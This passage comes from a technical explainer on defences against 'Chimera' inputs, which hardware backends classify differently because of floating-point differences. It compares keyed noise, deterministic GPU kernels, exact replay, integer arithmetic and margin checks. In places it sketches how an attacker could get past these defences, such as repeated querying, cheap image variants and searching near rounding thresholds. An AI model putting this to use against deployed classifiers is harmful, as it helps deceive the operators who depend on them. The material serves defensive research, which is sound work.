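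Möller and colleagues set d to 1,000 ULPs for FMNIST and 100,000 for CIFAR-10, the largest extent of the regions they had measured on each dataset. The noise did not reduce accuracy on the test images. They then repeated their attack, assuming that the attacker knew everything except the key. This attacker added noise generated from their own key during the search, hoping to find images on which the backends would disagree under any key.

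| | FMNIST | CIFAR-10, two CPU backends | CIFAR-10, CPU and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without noise | 19.20% | 18.04% | 95.26% |
| Success with noise | 0.00% | 0.69% | 0.00% |

The 18.04% is the doubtful average discussed earlier, but the drop is large whichever baseline is correct.

Oddly, the only examples that still worked despite the noise were between CPU backends. Conflicting regions between CPU backends rarely extend beyond 100 ULPs, so noise a thousand times larger should be most effective there. Regions between a CPU and a GPU can be as large as the noise, yet no example worked there. Perhaps a few CPU regions are much larger than average. Möller and colleagues do not explain the pattern, but they expect stronger noise to reduce the remaining 0.69%.

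### Weaknesses of keyed noise

Every platform must add the same noise to the same image. If two platforms used different keys, they would classify slightly different images. The noise is usually much larger than the rounding differences between backends, so the platforms would probably disagree more often than with no defence.

The same problem arises if the platforms compute the seed from slightly different numbers. Suppose two image libraries scale the pixels to the range 0 to 1, and their results differ in the last bit of one value. The generators then start from different seeds and produce unrelated noise. An operator could avoid this by computing the seed from the original 8-bit pixels and generating the noise with integer operations, which give the same result on every processor.

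The key also has to stay secret on every platform, which is realistic for data-centre servers but much harder for a phone or car that the attacker owns. An attacker with the key could compute the noise exactly and include it in the search, which would probably bring the success rate back to about its old level.

Another weakness comes from measuring the noise in ULPs, which are smaller for darker pixels. A change of 100,000 ULPs is about 1.5 grey levels for a bright pixel, about 0.01 for a pixel at grey level 1, and almost nothing for a completely black pixel. The noise may therefore protect dark images less well, although the published results do not separate images by brightness.

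Chimera examples still exist even when the defence works as intended. The backends disagree whenever the noisy image falls in a region where they assign different classes, and the noise only changes which images fall there. Accidental disagreements should be about as common as without the noise.

An attacker who can query both deployments could therefore submit candidates until the two classify one differently. If attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.69% would require about 145 candidates on average, and about 665 for a 99% chance of success. Attempts may not be independent, since some images may succeed often and others never. Möller and colleagues do not report this result, which is inferred from the published rate.

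An attacker could prepare candidates with little computation. Changing a single pixel by one level produces fresh noise, so the attacker could make many variants of one image near the boundary instead of running a new search each time. The test produced no conflicts for pairs with a GPU, but if it used the original 5,120 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.06%, or roughly one success in 1,700 attempts. Limiting the number of queries or watching for long series of nearly identical images would make this attack harder.

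### Batch-invariant kernels

If all backends returned the same bits, no Chimera example could exist, even for a model that a supplier had altered. Engineers have made the most progress towards identical outputs with language models, usually to make tests and audits repeatable.

One defence is to use kernels whose results don't depend on batch size. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published such kernels in September 2025. Its central claim, quoted on Simon Willison's blog, is that most language model services give varying answers because their load varies, and with it the batch size. The company's kernels divide each sum in the same way however many requests share the batch, and they made the output of the language model Qwen3-8B repeatable in vLLM.

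According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the kernels replace matrix multiplication, attention and a normalisation step called RMSNorm. LMSYS, the organisation behind the SGLang engine, built its own repeatable mode on this work.

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they cannot adapt to small batches by splitting sums across idle parts of the chip. Cankaya puts the loss at about 20% of throughput, while *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* gives the same figure for matrix multiplication alone. The slowdown may be avoidable, since Cankaya notes that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 claim minimal overhead for their own batch-invariant kernels.

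Batch-invariant kernels make each GPU consistent with itself, but different GPU generations can still return different bits. On mixed hardware, the kernels might even help an attacker, because a Chimera example should keep working when the batch size changes, until the operator changes the hardware or software. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it suggests that operators should not rely on batch invariance alone as a defence.

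### Computing in 32 bits

A simpler way to reduce differences between platforms is to use more digits. According to Yuan and colleagues, running a language model entirely in 32-bit floats takes about twice the memory and time of bfloat16. They propose a less demanding alternative called LayerCast, which stores the weights of the model's linear layers (its main matrix multiplications) in bfloat16. It converts each layer's weights to 32 bits just before multiplying, and does all the arithmetic at that precision.

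LayerCast used 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference. In the comparison of twelve setups described earlier, texts generated with LayerCast diverged on fewer than 3.4% of the mathematics problems, close to the 2.2% for full 32-bit inference.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* reports a test of LayerCast on three GPU types (A100, L40S and H100), using three models and four problem sets. In bfloat16, the generated text differed between at least two GPUs on 31 to 100% of the problems, depending on the model and the set. With LayerCast, it differed on none of the problems in seven of the twelve model and problem set combinations, and on at most 0.51% in the others.

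LayerCast makes the differences smaller but rarely removes them, because the GPUs still use Nvidia's ordinary matrix routines, which add numbers in different orders. In a test of seven matrix multiplications, none gave the same bits on all three GPUs. The lead of the most likely token over the runner-up was identical on an A100 and an L40S for only 4% of tokens. This lead typically differed between the two GPUs by about 0.00002, compared with 0.06 in bfloat16.

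Extra precision makes vulnerable tokens rarer, but no amount of it eliminates them. In the same study, about 1% of tokens had a lead below 0.1, and about one in 10,000 had a lead below 0.001. Within this range, making the numerical shift ten times smaller therefore makes vulnerable tokens about ten times rarer.

A rough calculation shows what this means for a whole answer. Suppose the share of tokens with a lead below x is 0.1·x, which fits both figures. A shift of size |Δ| between two GPUs can change the token only if it exceeds the lead and points in the right direction, so the chance of a change is about

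p = ½ · 0.1 · |Δ|.

If each token has probability p of changing, the chance of at least one change in an answer of L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. With LayerCast's typical shift of 0.00002, p is one in a million, so a 5,000-token answer diverges about 0.5% of the time. With bfloat16's shift of 0.06, p is 0.3%, and a 300-token answer diverges about 60% of the time. The study's own predictions used the full distributions of leads and shifts and were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates.

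These rates apply to ordinary prompts. An attacker looks for near-ties on purpose, so their rarity offers less protection. For image classifiers, 32-bit arithmetic does not prevent Chimera examples, since the successful searches described earlier all used it.

Using 64-bit floats would probably make chimera examples much harder to find. They have 29 more bits of precision than 32-bit floats, so the regions where backends disagree should shrink by a factor of about 500 million, while the spacing between 8-bit images would stay the same. But 64-bit floats would slow inference considerably on most GPUs, and the smaller regions could still contain some images.

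### A fixed order of addition across GPUs

ReproFuse, the method proposed in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, removes the differences in the linear layers altogether. Like LayerCast, it stores weights in bfloat16 and computes in 32 bits, but it replaces Nvidia's matrix routines with its own kernels. Four rules make their results independent of the GPU:

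- The kernels use only fused multiply-add instructions that follow IEEE 754. They avoid tensor cores, whose internal arithmetic varies between generations.
- Each kernel's settings depend only on the size of the matrices. Nothing times alternatives on the local GPU and picks the fastest.
- If a kernel splits a long sum, it always splits it at the same places and adds the partial results in the same order, without atomic additions.
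- The order of addition for one request stays the same for any batch of up to 64 requests while the model generates text.

The developers had good reason for the second rule. When they used a timing test to choose the settings, all three GPUs got the same settings for only three of nine matrix sizes. Repeating the test on a single GPU changed the settings for one of the nine.

All seven test multiplications gave the same bits on the A100, L40S and H100. The generated texts were also identical on every GPU across the twelve combinations of model and problem set, except for one answer by Qwen3-4B. In that answer, the two leading tokens were exactly tied on the H100, while on the other GPUs one led by 0.000004. The final answer was the same on all three.

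The developers traced that exception to attention, which still ran on ordinary kernels. Normalisation and the choice of token did too, and these parts affected more than that one answer. The A100 and the L40S produced identical logits for 98.4% of tokens, but when one of the GPUs was an H100, the lead was exactly equal for only 9.6%. The remaining differences were typically below 0.00001. An attacker could therefore still look for prompts that produce different answers on an H100 and another GPU. To rule out such prompts, every operation that affects the token would need a fixed order.

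ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast because it reads 16-bit weights from memory and converts them inside the multiplication kernel. But it doesn't use tensor cores, which do the fastest arithmetic on a modern GPU. In the developers' tests, an L40S ran most layers faster than an H100, which is usually much more powerful.

The same principle should work for image classifiers and for processors from other makers, since any processor that follows IEEE 754 gives the same result for a fused multiply-add. The developers call agreement across manufacturers an open problem because the software also differs. The Chimera search would find no examples if every step gave the same bits on every backend, but nobody appears to have run it against a classifier with fully fixed arithmetic.

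### Reproducing one platform exactly on another

Cankaya makes the differences reproducible rather than removing them. An operator keeps the normal, fast kernels and records five things for each run: the GPU model, the exact weights, how the model is divided among GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size normally changes while the service runs, and recording it takes one number per step. If the kernels contain no atomic additions, someone with the same kind of GPU can then repeat the calculation and get the same bits.

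Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary CPU. It reproduces the hardware details described earlier, including the tensor cores' rounding and the approximate exponentials. For one exponential function, it uses a 4 GB table of the GPU's result for every possible 32-bit input. In tests on Qwen3-4B, the program matched all the intermediate results of the feed-forward blocks on an A100, L40, L40S and H100. For an attention block processing 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million values.

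Imitating the server exactly does not stop a Chimera example from getting two labels, but it removes the deniability that makes such an example attractive to an attacker. The investigator in the online shop could run the knife photograph through the imitation and get "spoon" again. The shop could also use the imitation for its preview, so the employee would see the label the server would assign.

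Replaying a request by imitating a GPU does not slow the server, but the replay itself is slow. Cankaya's estimates imply that replaying a 6,000-token request to a model with 100 billion active parameters would take at least 12 minutes on one server processor. That is acceptable for investigating an incident or checking a random sample, but not for answering every request.

So far, the program covers only Nvidia GPUs and dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many of the largest language models use only some of their parameters for each token, so it does not cover them. It also lacks some of Nvidia's proprietary kernels for short inputs on the H100 generation. The shop would need a new imitation for its image classifier, because convolutions use different kernels.

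### Integer arithmetic

Integer arithmetic seems to be an easier defence. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't change the result as long as the total fits in the available bits.

In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) tested whether models converted to 8-bit integers return the same labels on different devices. Shin ran the image classifier ResNet-50 on 1,000 photographs, using one model file with fixed conversion factors. The devices included a Raspberry Pi 5, a desktop PC with an Intel processor, a small Arm board and Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles.

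| Devices compared | Same integer kernel? | Same label with 32-bit floats | Same label with 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson CPU and Raspberry Pi 5 | yes | 1000 | 1000 |
| Small Arm board and Raspberry Pi 5 | no | 1000 | 965 |
| Small Arm board and Intel PC | no | 1000 | 961 |
| Raspberry Pi 5 and Intel PC | no | 1000 | 958 |
| Jetson GPU and Jetson CPU | no | 1000 | 961 |

The disagreements come from rescaling rather than addition. A sum of 8-bit products needs up to 32 bits, but the next layer expects 8-bit numbers, so the backend multiplies the sum by a conversion factor and rounds to a whole number. If the sum is 1,250 and the factor is 0.01, the exact result is 12.5. One kernel may compute a value slightly below that and round to 12, while another computes a value slightly above and rounds to 13. These results differ by a full 8-bit step, which is much larger than a typical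 32-bit rounding difference.

In each pair with different kernels, the two devices gave different labels to 35 to 42 photographs. If each device gives the same labels every time, these photographs are Chimera examples found without a deliberate search. With 32-bit floats, none of the same photographs received different labels, though a deliberate search might still find some that do.

The problem barely shows in average accuracy. On the Jetson, the integer model classified 76.2% of the photographs correctly on the GPU and 75.0% on the CPU, but the two disagreed on 39 labels.

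A shared kernel solved the problem for the Jetson CPU and the Raspberry Pi, despite their different processors and software versions. Shin warns that sharing a kernel is awkward for redundant systems built on deliberately different hardware. Designers could instead write an exact specification of the rescaling step for every manufacturer to follow, but a mistake in it would affect all the computers.

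Another proposed remedy is to allow only powers of two as conversion factors, so that rescaling just shifts the binary digits. Shin cites a concurrent experiment by Teng-Ruei Chen in which the restriction made two kernels on one GPU agree exactly. Between the Raspberry Pi and the Intel PC, however, agreement fell from 958 photographs to 919 with factors rounded to the nearest power of two, and to 869 with factors rounded up. Shin's measurements suggest that the kernels did not perform the shift identically and that the coarser factors enlarged their differences.

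Integer arithmetic also has unpredictable effects on speed and accuracy. It made the classifier up to 2.1 times as fast on processors with special instructions for it, but about 1.7 times as slow on those without. Some chips don't accept a developer's conversion factors. A Qualcomm chip ignored them without warning, and accuracy dropped from 75% to 0.5%. Shin tested only one device of each type, so the exact rates may not hold for other devices or models.

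### Margin checks

An operator who can't make the platforms agree can still look for inputs they might classify differently. The margin condition limits these to inputs with a margin of at most 2ε, where ε is the largest difference in any logit between platforms. Each platform can calculate its own margin with almost no extra computation.

Suppose all the platforms and one fixed reference setting stay within ε of each other. If a platform's margin is above 2ε, it returns its own label. Otherwise it sends the input to the reference and returns the label from there. Under this rule, two platforms can never return different labels:

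- If both use the reference, they return the same label.
- If neither uses it, their margins are too large for a conflict.
- If only one uses it, the other has a margin above 2ε. The reference is within ε of that platform, so it must give the same label too.

The reference could be a particular server with fixed software, or an exact imitation of one. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) uses an H100 running entirely in 32 bits as the reference for measuring errors in five language models. A similar setup could settle close decisions if the operator also keeps the batch size fixed.

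The platform could also withhold the label when the margin is small, or pass the input to a person. This takes fewer resources but gives a weaker guarantee. If the margin is just above 2ε on one platform and just below it on another, only the first returns a label. An attacker could search for such an input, but the two platforms would still never return contradictory labels. In the online shop, the office computer would flag the knife photograph as a near-tie instead of labelling it "knife".

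Choosing ε is the difficult part. As with the rounding allowances for certificates, a measured value can be too small and a proven limit far too large. A value measured on models without backdoors also does not protect against a model that has one.

For an image classifier in 32-bit floats, the check should add little computation because very few ordinary images come close to a tie. For language models, the added computation depends on the number format. Given the distribution of leads in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, a threshold of 0.1 would flag about 10 tokens in a 1,000-token answer. That threshold would still be too low for many bfloat16 models, whose typical shift is 0.06. With 32-bit arithmetic, a threshold of 0.001 would flag about one token in 10,000.

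Checking a flagged token also takes more computation than checking an image, because the reference has to process all the preceding text. The same study describes a related system, LLM-42, which generates text quickly, periodically repeats the calculation in a fixed setting, and rolls back if the results differ. It is designed only to make output repeatable on one type of GPU. Attackers might also overload the reference by sending many inputs that produce near-ties. No published study appears to have tested a margin check against Chimera examples.

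### Why rounding the logits does not help

Rounding the logits to a few digits usually removes the tiny differences between backends, but it fails when a logit lies close to a rounding threshold.

Suppose both backends give "dog" a logit of exactly 1.23. For "cat", the first computes 1.2349999 and the second 1.2350001. Without rounding, both return "cat" by about 0.005. After rounding to two decimal places, the first has a tie at 1.23, while the second has "cat" ahead at 1.24. If the software resolves ties in favour of "dog", the first backend returns "dog" and the second still returns "cat".

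Rounding the scores before choosing a label can make backends disagree on an input where they previously agreed, because their scores can fall on opposite sides of a rounding threshold. Coarser rounding makes these thresholds rarer but produces more ties, and finer rounding does the reverse. Any rule that turns gradually changing scores into a fixed set of labels must switch labels somewhere, and the backends can fall on different sides of the switch. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can search for chimera examples near that point.

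### Comparing the defences

Operators can sometimes avoid the problem without these methods by classifying each input once and reusing the label. If the shop's server used the label that the employee approved, the knife seller would gain nothing from a disagreement between backends. This doesn't work for redundant computers, which must classify each input independently so that their results can be compared.

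| Defence | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 30 to 40% of successful searches, fewer if the attacker searches for longer | Retraining with repeated attacks |
| Keyed noise | Nearly all single attempts by an attacker without the key; not repeated guessing or accidental conflicts | No measured loss of accuracy; a secret key and identical noise on every platform |
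| Batch-invariant kernels | Differences caused by batch size on one type of GPU | About 20% of speed, possibly much less with newer kernels |
| LayerCast | Most differences in a language model's text, but not deliberate searches | 32-bit computing time; 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference |
| ReproFuse | All differences in linear layers across three Nvidia GPU types; small ones remain elsewhere | No use of tensor cores, though faster than LayerCast |
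| Recording and exact replay | Failures that investigators cannot reproduce, but not the conflict itself | Almost nothing for the server; slow replay if the same GPU is unavailable |
| 8-bit integers with a shared kernel | All label conflicts on 1,000 photographs in the one pair tested | The same kernel on every device; slower on some processors |
| Margin check with a reference | All label conflicts, if ε is large enough | A second calculation for every near-tie |
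| Margin check that declines | Contradictory labels, if ε is large enough; one platform may still answer while another declines | Unanswered inputs or human review |
| Rounding the logits | Some conflicts, while creating others | Almost no computing time, but a false sense of safety |
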